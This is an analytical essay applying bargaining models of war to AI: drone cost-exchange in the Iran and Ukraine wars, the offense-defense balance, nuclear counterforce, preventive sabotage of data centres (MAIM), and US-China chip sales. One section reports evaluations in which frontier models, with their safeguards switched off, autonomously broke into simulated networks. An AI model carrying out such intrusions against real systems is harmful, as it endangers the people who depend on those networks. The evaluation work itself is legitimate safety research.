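*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024), a response paper for a conference on the economics of AI, considers four components of bargaining between states: the power to win a war, the costs of war, what each side demands, and uncertainty about any of the others. Lindsay argues that AI could affect all four, and not always in ways that make war more likely.

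If AI lowers the cost of war for both sides, the bargaining range shrinks. In Fearon's example of dividing $100, the range runs from $30 to $70 when war costs each player $20, but only from $45 to $55 when it costs each player $5.

A narrow range of possible settlements leaves less room for mistakes about who would win. Suppose each player believes it has a 60% chance of winning a $100 prize. If war costs each player $20, each expects $40 from fighting, and they can still settle. If war costs each player $5, each expects $55, and no division of $100 can give both that much. In general, they can settle only if their estimated chances of winning add up to no more than 100% plus their combined costs as a percentage of the prize. That limit is 140% when war costs each player $20 and 110% when it costs each player $5.

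AI could also widen the range, because it helps each side destroy more of what the other has.

Lindsay expects A to concede more rather than fight if both sides can see that AI has made B stronger. War then becomes less likely, while B gets more by threatening it. But many military uses of AI depend on stealth or surprise. B can't demonstrate a hidden capability without helping A counter it, so A may resist a demand it would have accepted if it had known B's real strength.

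AI can also make the prize of a war more valuable. Lindsay's example is Taiwan, whose chip factories could make the island more important to the United States. A more valuable prize gives a state more reason to attack even if no weapon becomes cheaper, provided that what makes the prize valuable (here, the factories) would survive the war.

### Attacks on weaker states

Suppose a strong state has a 90% chance of winning something worth 5, so it expects to win 4.5. If its forces would cost 6, it doesn't fight. If autonomous weapons cut that cost to 2 and its opponent cannot damage it, the state gains by fighting.

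Strong states might therefore start to threaten weak ones over issues they used to ignore. Sterbenz and Trager suggest that American drone operations in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen may partly reflect this shift. They note that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot.

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) also expects force to be used more often, but to be less decisive. A weaker side gains little by destroying machines when it can't reach the people who operate them. It can give in or attack the stronger side's leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually civilians. Gartzke recalls that a Somali warlord persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu by inflicting 18 American casualties. Lindsay cites evidence that militants attacked by drones tend to attack civilians more. A stronger side that loses almost nothing at the start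 of a war may therefore lose more as it continues.

A state that wins battles cheaply still needs large numbers of people to patrol streets and control crowds if it occupies the territory. Gartzke thinks the cost of this labour was one reason states lost interest in conquest in the later twentieth century, and that cheap ground robots could revive that interest. If he is right, automation could remove a cost that has deterred strong states even when they were sure of winning. But no army has yet relied on robots to run an occupation, and a population that resists human soldiers may find robots easier to sabotage.

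Sterbenz and Trager focus on a target without autonomous weapons, but it is becoming harder to assume that a target has none. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military is deploying small AI models at scale on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. A state doesn't need the largest models or data centres to put AI in a drone. Weak states can also do a lot of damage with drones that contain hardly any AI.

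### What the Iran war cost

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran was much weaker, but it had large numbers of Shaheds, drones that fly to a target up to about 1,200 miles away and explode on impact. Most of the prices below come from El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*. The Coyote's price comes from The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's Drones Cost a Fraction of the U.S. Weapons Shooting Them Down*, and the Sting's from Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*.

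| Weapon | Purpose | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed | Attack | $20,000–$50,000 |
| Sting (Ukrainian drone) | Stops drones | From $1,400 |
| Coyote (American drone) | Stops drones | $126,500 |
| Patriot missile | Stops missiles, aircraft and drones | $4 million |
| THAAD missile | Stops ballistic missiles | $12 million |

A Patriot interceptor costs 80 to 200 times as much as a Shahed drone. Suppose Iran launches ten Shaheds at $35,000 each. The defenders stop nine by firing one $4 million Patriot at each, and the tenth reaches its target. The defenders spend $36 million, and Iran spends $350,000.

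America's partners in the Gulf fired hundreds of Patriot interceptors at drones. American forces used few, if any, and relied on air-to-air missiles that cost up to $1 million. Supply was a problem as well as price. The Spokesman-Review reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones within days of the first attack, while Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 PAC-3 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025.

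Iran's use of its drones resembles what Gartzke expected of a weaker side. In Hindustan Times' *$20,000 drones vs $4 million air-defense*, Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center says Iran hoped to exhaust the defenders' interceptors and break the political will of the Gulf states, so that they would press America and Israel to stop. Fox News reports that Iranian strikes killed six American service members in Kuwait and damaged airports and hotels in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

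The price gap may not last. A Sting costs far less than the Shahed it is meant to destroy, although its price does not include radar or trained crews. Its maker claims a 90% success rate. In *Iran war's new defence lesson*, Stephen describes a race in the United States and India to build interceptor drones for $5,000.

Comparing the prices of weapons is also a poor way to judge what the war cost. The Pentagon estimated that it had cost at least $47.1 billion by 16 October. According to El Cronista, this included about $29 billion to replace munitions, $11.9 billion in extra operating costs and $6.1 billion for lost equipment. The estimate left out repairs to damaged American bases, and the Gulf states had costs of their own. But $47.1 billion is less than 0.2% of annual American GDP.

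Iran's drones made attacking Iran more expensive, but not expensive enough to deter the United States, whose cities they could not reach. Almost all of the Pentagon's costs were for its forces and none were for damage at home, and cheaper weapons make the most difference to a state in that position.

### When both armies have drones

In Ukraine, both sides use drones on a huge scale, and the attacker's losses have been enormous. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published estimates of casualties (the dead, wounded and missing) in January and July 2026. *Russia’s 1.2 million casualties in Ukraine dwarf all its conflicts* (Lendon 2026) reports the January figures. The July figures come from *Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe 2026) and from accounts of that study in Straight Arrow News (*Russia bears the brunt as Ukraine war casualties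 exceed 2 million*) and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Център за анализи*).

| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian casualties | 1.2 million | 1.4 million |
| Russian deaths | 275,000–325,000 | 400,000–450,000 |
| Ukrainian casualties | 500,000–600,000 | 525,000–625,000 |
| Ukrainian deaths | 100,000–140,000 | 125,000–150,000 |

Between the two estimates, Russian casualties rose by about 200,000 and Ukrainian casualties by about 25,000, which matches the ratio of roughly 8 to 1 that CSIS gives for the first half of 2026. The ratio was usually between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 earlier in the war, and CSIS attributes the change to Ukraine's more effective use of drones. Drones seem to have spared Ukrainian soldiers, but Ukraine was defending itself.

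Nobody can verify these figures independently, and other estimates are higher. Barrett (2026), in *Estimates of Russians killed in Ukraine surpass all combined US war deaths*, put Russian deaths at more than 700,000 by November. The fighting since July can't explain the whole difference. Even at the rate of 1,000 deaths a day that NATO's secretary-general reported in December 2025, only about 150,000 more Russians would have died by late November, so the higher estimate must come from a different way of counting.

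Cheap weapons have not reduced what Russia spends on soldiers. According to Straight Arrow News, its spending on military personnel rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to more than $50 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of government spending. Russia offers recruits sign-up bonuses of $80,000, more than the price of a Shahed drone. Ukrainian drones have hit refineries and fuel depots far behind the front and reduced Russia's refining capacity by 700,000 barrels a day.

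Russia has gained very little land in return. Lendon reports that it took less than 1.5% of Ukraine's territory in the two years before January 2026. According to 24 Chasa, the first half of 2026 was the first time in years that it failed to expand the area under its control.

Drones are only part of the explanation, since CSIS also credits Ukraine's trenches, mines, anti-tank obstacles and artillery. AI is an even smaller part, because human pilots steer most of the drones at the front. The war is therefore better evidence about cheap unmanned weapons than about autonomous ones. If AI let one person control dozens of drones, an army could also save on pilots, but so could its enemy.

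### Why cheap weapons can make a war longer

The cost of a war depends on its length as well as its monthly cost. Suppose B's cost of 20 comes from ten months of fighting at 2 a month. If AI lowered the monthly cost to 1.2, a war of the same length would cost 12. But if the war lasted twenty months, it would cost 24, more than the original 20.

Gartzke gives several reasons to expect longer wars. A side that loses its machines can build new ones, so defeating them settles little unless the winner also destroys the factories. Losing machines also reveals little about how much each side is prepared to suffer, and the two sides may not agree on terms until they find out. A side whose robots have lost can refuse to concede until the enemy starts to hurt its people. He points out that bombing alone did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait in 1991.

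Lindsay draws a similar lesson from Ukraine, where drones have made attrition worse. He adds that better information does not necessarily let an army manage with fewer weapons, and can make it rely more on sheer numbers in a long war.

If A has cheap drones too, B's savings may disappear. In the example, AI cut the cost of B's forces from 6 to 2. If A's drones raised the damage to B from 14 to 18, the war would again cost B 20, even if it lasted no longer.

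However, long and expensive drone wars make A safer only if B's leaders expect their own war to go the same way, because B decides whether to attack before it knows how the war will go. If its generals expect a quick war that costs 11, B will attack even if the war ends up costing 24. Hindustan Times reported that at the beginning of the Iran war, Donald Trump suggested the campaign might last a month, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said "this is not endless". A ceasefire in April collapsed in July, and in November there was still no agreement to end the war.

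### Major powers in a third country

The wars in Iran and Ukraine are not direct evidence about war between two major powers, since neither country is one. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model to study a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war, and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to use force against a third country.

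The setting strongly affects what such a model can show. When major powers fight over someone else's territory, they may spare each other's cities, in which case military forces make up more of the cost of war. The powers also have less to gain from winning.

Suppose B could seize a small neighbour worth 15 to it. There is a 50% chance that A would send forces to help the neighbour. B would have a 90% chance of winning if A stayed out and a 30% chance if A came, or 60% overall, so it expects to win 9. Its forces would cost 6, and sanctions and limited strikes another 4. At a total of 10, B holds back. If AI cuts the cost of its forces to 2, the total is 6 and B attacks. In the earlier example the same saving made no difference, because A could do so much damage to B at home. (These numbers are invented, and the RAND model is a different one.)

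The dissertation recommends that the United States respond by improving its own chances of success and lowering the cost of mobilising, rather than by making fighting cheaper. In the example, if mobilising became so cheap that A was 90% likely to send help, B's overall chance of winning would fall to 36%. B would then expect to win only 5.4, less than the war would cost, so it would hold back again.

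Sterbenz and Trager's argument suggests a difficulty with this. When a war could be very costly, sending machines does little to show that a state is willing to bear that cost. Cheap drones can help A arrive in time, but B may still doubt that A will keep fighting after losing them. A may therefore still need to station soldiers where B would have to kill them, because their deaths would make it politically hard for A to back down.

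*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) is more pessimistic about major powers. It warns that heavy use of autonomous weapons would make it easier for them to start wars with each other, and that replacing soldiers with machines would make war more acceptable at home. It recommends that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield.

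This could happen if rulers mind losing soldiers more than they mind other losses. Suppose B's rulers count the full 6 that forces would cost, because dead soldiers make the public angry, but only half of the 14 in damage. They act as if the war would cost 13, just above the threshold of 12, so they don't attack. If autonomous weapons cut the cost of forces to 2, the rulers act as if the war would cost 9, and they attack A even though the war would really cost B 16.

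But this would work only if rulers were unusually indifferent to damage at home. Burning refineries and fuel rationing are harder to hide from the public than deaths at a distant front. The RAND dissertation also tested whether using robots would change Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. It found no significant effect, and moral arguments had the most influence. A single scenario can't rule the danger out, though, and a government that depends on a small circle of officers and officials may care more about their opinion than the public's.

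## Whether AI favours the attacker

Even if war costs the same, AI could also tempt B to attack by improving the attacker's odds of winning. In the worked example, the deal gives B a 62% chance of winning, and A can safely sign if war costs 20. If attacking adds 10 percentage points to a side's chance of winning, B's chance rises to 72%. B would then attack, because attacking leaves it with 72 − 20 = 52, more than the 50 it already holds. A would end with 4 + 28 − 20 = 12, so it refuses the deal.

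The table shows how much of the stake B would have left after attacking, for several sizes of this bonus. B keeps 50 if it stays at peace.

| Attacker's bonus | B attacks after the deal | B attacks without a deal | A's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 42 | 30 | Sign |
| 5 points | 47 | 35 | Sign |
| 10 points | 52 | 40 | Refuse |
| 25 points | 67 | 55 | Refusing doesn't keep the peace |

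In the general inequality, the bonus is added to the effect of the deal. Starting from an even balance, B attacks if:

stake × (conversion rate × relative gain + attacker's bonus) > cost of war

A bonus of 10 points therefore raises the threshold from 12 to 22. B could still save the deal by taking 9 and giving A 5. B's chance of winning an attack would then be 68%, so attacking would be worth 48 to B after subtracting the cost of war. If A could prevent an attack with a concession, it would have to give up only 2, so it would do better to sign the original deal and make the concession.

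Once the bonus exceeds 20 points, neither refusing the deal nor equalising the gains prevents war. With a bonus of 25, either side would still end with 55 by attacking and 5 by being the victim. Refusing the deal would improve A's odds in the war. The two sides could not settle either, because each would demand more than half of the stake in return for not attacking. Fearon showed in 1995 that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and can close it.

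A smaller bonus can cause a war just because one side fears an attack. Under the deal that gives A 5 and B 9, with a bonus of 10, neither side wants a war. A has 55 if neither side attacks, 37 if it strikes first and only 17 if B does. A would therefore strike if it thought the chance of an attack by B was above 47%, even if B had no plan to attack. Without the bonus, A would gain nothing by striking first.

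### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Theorists have mostly treated the offense-defense balance as a fixed feature of an era's technology. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that it also depends on how much both sides invest, and that it can shift from favouring one side to favouring the other as they invest more. They leave aside the advantage of moving first and compare how much each side gains from its investment. (Ben Garfinkel is not the economist of the same surname who models trade between rivals.)

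Their simplest case is an invasion. The attacker chooses where to strike, while the defender has to guard the whole front. If both armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops at one thinly held place and break through. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. As both armies grow, the attacker runs out of room to concentrate and the defender fills the gaps. Defenders also have an advantage at any given place, since advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover.

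The article's main numerical example has a front with ten possible points of attack. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. The table applies the article's formula to armies of equal size, measured in units of the largest force that can usefully fight at one point.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
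| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If each army has 2 units, for instance, the attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets a total of 1.2 through. If each army has 5 units, the attacker loses every unit it sends.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies used deception to make the Germans spread their troops over many possible landing sites, but the landings were still difficult and brought heavy losses. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more easily. With far fewer on both sides, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything.

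The same pattern appears in the search for *zero days*, software flaws that attackers can exploit because the developers don't know about them. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. If each finds 10, the attacker will on average have 9 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, but falls back to 9 if each finds 90, because the defender has then found nearly all the flaws. Better search tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each can find half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

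If A and B agreed to share an AI tool that raised each side's finds from 10 to 50, neither would gain relative to the other, but both would become more vulnerable to attack. A therefore can't assume that an equal exchange of AI technology is safe.

The simple model leaves out several things that affect how soon the defender benefits. In that model, the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If both sides' tools became good enough to find all 100 flaws but the defender repaired only 80% of them in time, the attacker would still have 20 to use. New software also brings new flaws. But two AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender. They conclude that the short-term effect is ambiguous and that the long-term effect favours defence if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

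Missile defence is probably an exception. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe apply to a warship, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 80% and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, 4% of the missiles get through on average. That is 0.4 missiles in an attack of 10 but 40 in an attack of 1,000, even though interceptors outnumber missiles two to one in both cases. To saturate the sky, the ship would have to launch so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. Drones that hover and coordinate might manage this better, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think large swarms could eventually favour the defender, but they are far from certain.

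### What AI has done to cyberattack

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them, and can recover from damage. Lohn also considered 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict and listed 44 ways AI might affect it. He found the domain too varied to say in general whether AI will help offence or defence.

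AI could weaken arguments on both sides of Lohn's list. It makes attacks faster, which reduces the advantage defenders get from the time an attack takes. It could also reduce the advantage attackers get from defenders' greater bureaucracy, if an AI system found and repaired flaws without waiting for approval.

Tests of AI systems measure the attacking side much better than the defending side. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the longest cyber task a model can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than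 either trend predicted. They solved the longest tasks so reliably that AISI could no longer measure their limits with any precision.

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. A newer version of the model later completed it in 6 of 10. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

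AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

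Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection but no security team to notice the intruder and respond. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, warned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

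A wartime attack would also have to achieve more than the models' goal in Zero Energy, which was to obtain one administrator's credentials, with no deadline. A general needs an air-defence network to fail at a particular hour and stay down until the aircraft have passed. The defender may have backups, disconnect the network, or use an equally good model to look for intruders.

An invented example shows how much reliability matters. Suppose B could add 15 points to its chance of winning by disabling five separate networks at once, but would gain nothing if any of them kept working. If each attack had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed 59% of the time. The plan would then add about 9 points to B's chance on average, and B would attack after the deal, even at a cost of 20. If active defenders reduced each attack's chance of success to 70%, all five would succeed only 17% of the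 time. The plan would then add 2.5 points on average, and B would stay at peace. Tests on a range without defenders can't show which case is closer to the truth.

The record of war so far suggests that cyberattacks give attackers a modest advantage. Lohn notes that they have played a somewhat limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which lends some support to the view that they help attackers less than people once believed. But most of that evidence predates the models that solved AISI's ranges.

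More recent evidence from peacetime suggests that attacks are increasing. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) says the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states. However, the number of reports reveals little about the damage, and the spread of capable models has not always led to disaster. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

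In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but not to change their goals fundamentally. A's decision about a deal depends on whether better attacks would help B win a war. Better espionage, sabotage and extortion could hurt A badly without helping B win. They would give A reason to improve its security, but not necessarily to refuse a deal.

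### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

The largest possible advantage for an attacker would be the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. States protect these weapons mainly by hiding them in submarines or on trucks that move around. AI might help an attacker find them. It could pick out the faint sound of a submarine from ocean noise, combine that with data from satellites and underwater drones, and predict where the submarine will go next. It could also search satellite images for missile trucks much faster than human analysts. If some missiles survived, AI might help the attacker's defences tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors.

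In the earlier example, A's retaliation would have done 1,000 worth of damage to B, and an expected loss of 7 was enough to keep B from attacking after the deal. Suppose A has four submarines, each able to do a quarter of that damage. If B had a 90% chance of destroying each one, it would still expect 100 worth of damage. To bring its expected loss below 7, B would need a chance above 99.3% of destroying each one.

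Missile defence would make the task easier. If B could also stop 90% of the missiles that A launched, it would need only a 93% chance of destroying each submarine. A government that assesses tracking and missile defence separately could therefore conclude that its deterrent is safe even though the two together threaten it.

A can respond by building quieter submarines, keeping them in waters it controls, sending out decoys that sound like them, and jamming or deceiving B's sensors. It can also hide missile trucks in tunnels and move them more often. Against missile defence, it can add warheads and decoys. If B fires two interceptors at each of 100 warheads, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of a hit, 4 warheads get through. If A adds 100 convincing decoys and B has no more interceptors, B can fire only one at each object, and 20 warheads get through. If AI then raised the chance of a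 hit to 95%, 5 warheads would still get through.

Militaries have sometimes found hidden weapons and sometimes failed to. The United States tracked Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed for much of the Cold War, until the Soviets built quieter submarines. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies controlled the sky and searched for Iraq's mobile missile launchers from the air for weeks, but could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors and decoys have both improved greatly since then.

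Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that even a state far ahead in AI would struggle to escape nuclear retaliation. An attacker would need to succeed against nearly every weapon on the first attempt, and its rival would meanwhile be working on countermeasures. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, had gone further in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI may help those who hide and deceive as much as those who search. In the example, if B saw even a 5% chance that A had fooled its whole tracking system, B's expected loss would be 50, and it would not attack.

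Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) supports those who doubt that retaliation will remain secure. It argues that more accurate weapons and better sensors had already made nuclear forces easier to destroy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises the more radical fear that AI systems able to improve themselves might give one state such a lead in weapons research that no rival could resist it. Today's sensors would then be a poor guide to what that state could do.

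The case that an arsenal would survive seems stronger for large arsenals and for the near future, because B has to be almost certain of success and cannot rehearse the attack on the real target. Small arsenals are more exposed. If B could find and destroy 98% of A's mobile missiles, an average of 4 out of 200 would survive, but only 0.4 out of 20. Nobody knows what an AI system far better than today's at science would discover, so the more radical fear is hard to confirm or refute.

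A's response could be dangerous even if its weapons were safe. A government that feared losing them might plan to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, before it knew whether the report was true. This would make a deliberate first strike less attractive and an accidental war more likely.

### Attacking before a rival's lead grows

If B gains a lead in AI quickly, A, the state falling behind, could also have a motive to attack. Because of the commitment problem, B can't reassure A by promising restraint. By the reasoning in Powell's 2006 article, A prefers to fight now if it expects to lose more from the shift in power than the two sides together would lose by fighting.

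Suppose that A and B are equally strong today, that war would cost each of them 20 of the 100 at stake, and that B's lead in AI will take effect next year. If A attacks now, it has an even chance of winning and expects to end with 50 − 20 = 30. If it waits, B can demand as much next year as it could expect to get by fighting. With a 75% chance of winning, B could demand 55 and leave A with 45, so A would wait. With a 95% chance, B could demand 75 and leave A with 25, so A would attack now. A is indifferent when B's chance of winning next year is 90%, because the shift in power is then worth 40, the combined cost of war.

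An attacker's bonus makes the problem worse. If striking today added 10 points to A's chance of winning, A would expect 40 from a war now and would attack once it expected B's chance to exceed 80%.

A might prefer sabotage, which costs less than war. It could corrupt the data that B uses to train its models, damage the power supply of a data centre, or recruit an insider. Suppose an attempt costs A 3. It has a 60% chance of holding B level, a 20% chance of failing without consequences, and a 20% chance of starting a war at today's odds.

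| B's expected chance of winning next year | A waits | A attacks now | A tries sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45 | 30 | 42 |
| 85% | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| 95% | 25 | 30 | 38 |

Sabotage becomes worthwhile when A expects B's chance to exceed about 79%, well below the threshold for open attack. A state might therefore respond with sabotage to a lead that it would never go to war over.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence based on this temptation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first through covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. A state that expected this would not make the bid. They argue that data centres are vulnerable enough for such threats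 to work, and they recommend building them away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would find it hard to see a rival's progress, to agree on what should trigger an attack, and to be confident that sabotage would succeed. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a state that attacks, MAIM threatens a state for developing a technology, often before anyone knows what the technology will do. Its threats could therefore cause the conflict they are meant to prevent.

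The critics seem right that MAIM would be much less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a decisive lead may look much like one that will produce a slightly better model. B could also keep copies of its models elsewhere and disperse its data centres, which would make sabotage less effective. These are reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, but they don't show that a frightened state would refrain from carrying it out.

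Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that an attacker can often buy time but seldom settles the matter. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger secret programme. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz plant, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, exploited four zero days, yet Iran went on enriching uranium. Time may be worth more in AI, where progress is faster. If the length of cyber tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a state that falls 9.4 months behind has models that can handle tasks only a quarter as long. (Longer tasks do not translate directly into military strength, so this measures the speed of the technology rather than of any shift in power.)

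Doubt about the military value of AI gives A a reason to wait. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's lead will raise its odds to 95%, and an 80% chance that it will change nothing, waiting is worth 45 on average and sabotage only 42. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study by Mueller and colleagues, distinguishes a *pre-emptive* attack, on an enemy about to strike, from a *preventive* one, on an enemy that may become dangerous later. Evidence for a preventive attack is usually weaker because it concerns what a rival will be able to do, and choose to do, years from now.

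Nuclear weapons affect A's choice too. If an attempt at sabotage had even a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear war in which A lost 1,000, its value in the last row of the table would fall from 38 to 28, little better than waiting. A would also have less to fear from waiting if it kept a secure ability to retaliate, since B could not then expect to win everything A has without unacceptable losses. A is therefore most tempted to act early if it believes that AI will soon let B find its submarines. B can reduce that temptation by avoiding research that would make them easier to find.

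## Applying the test to AI agreements between rivals

During 2026 the United States let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. In September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The two countries have not agreed to slow the development of more powerful AI, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the talks involve no commitment to do so.

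The table answers the four questions for each deal, including a hypothetical slowdown, from the point of view of the United States.

| | Selling H200s | Exchanging incident reports and safety methods | Slowing down together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains more? | China, in computing power, at least for a few years | Reports help both about equally. Methods help the side with less reliable systems | China, if the terms let it catch up |
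| How fast does the gain convert? | Within months for hacking, over years for most weapons | Reports barely convert. Methods might within months | As fast as China can catch up or cheat |
| What cost of war would justify refusal? | One only slightly too high for China to attack already | The same, if the methods improve weapons | One that a state with better AI could bear, because it could limit the war or escape retaliation |
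| What attacker's advantage would justify refusal? | Hacking that could disable defences at the start of a war | False reports that could delay the response to an attack | A secret lead of a few months that would be enough for a surprise attack |
| What does the answer rest on? | It depends on how much computing power China could get without the sale. | It depends on what the two sides hand over. | It depends on the terms and on how soon each side could detect cheating. |

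### Selling chips

In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would relax the 2022 export controls and allow sales of the H200 to approved buyers. Detailed rules followed in January, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Buyers had to pass checks, and independent testers had to examine the chips. Shipments to China could be at most half the size of those to American customers. The US government charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the three months to 25 October.

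On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had acted against Chinese firms that use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

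China's gain from the H200 is computing power, so comparing it with Nvidia's revenue is a poor way to judge who gains more military strength. Suppose American firms have the equivalent of 10 million H200s and Chinese firms have 1 million. (These totals are invented.) If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong reached China, the American lead would fall from 10 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Several large firms had reportedly obtained 10,000 chips each. If only four Chinese firms received that many, the lead would still be 9.6 to 1.

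The sale matters less if China can get computing power elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that China's own chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the H200 would add a lot to China's computing power. But refusing to sell H200s achieved little as long as Chinese firms could rent better American chips in Malaysia, so the November rule makes a refusal more effective.

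In the longer run, selling chips might hold China back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Suppose the sales give China 6 extra units of computing power a year for two years, but take so many customers from its own chipmakers that it has 4 fewer units a year for the next five. Compared with no sales, China would be 12 units ahead after two years and 8 behind after seven.

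The American government should then refuse to sell if it fears a war soon, but sell if it fears one ten years from now. China's incentives would be the reverse, so it would do better not to buy if it expected no war soon. Both governments could therefore restrict the same trade without either making a mistake.

How soon the chips could help China's military depends on what they are used for. Suppose China needs three months to buy and install them, six to train a model, and twenty-four to build the model into a weapon and test it with troops. The United States would then have almost three years to respond. Hacking requires fewer steps. An intelligence agency that already had a capable model could run more copies of it as soon as the chips were working. Drones may not need H200s, since the small models that Gupta and Reddie describe being used in Ukraine run on much weaker processors.

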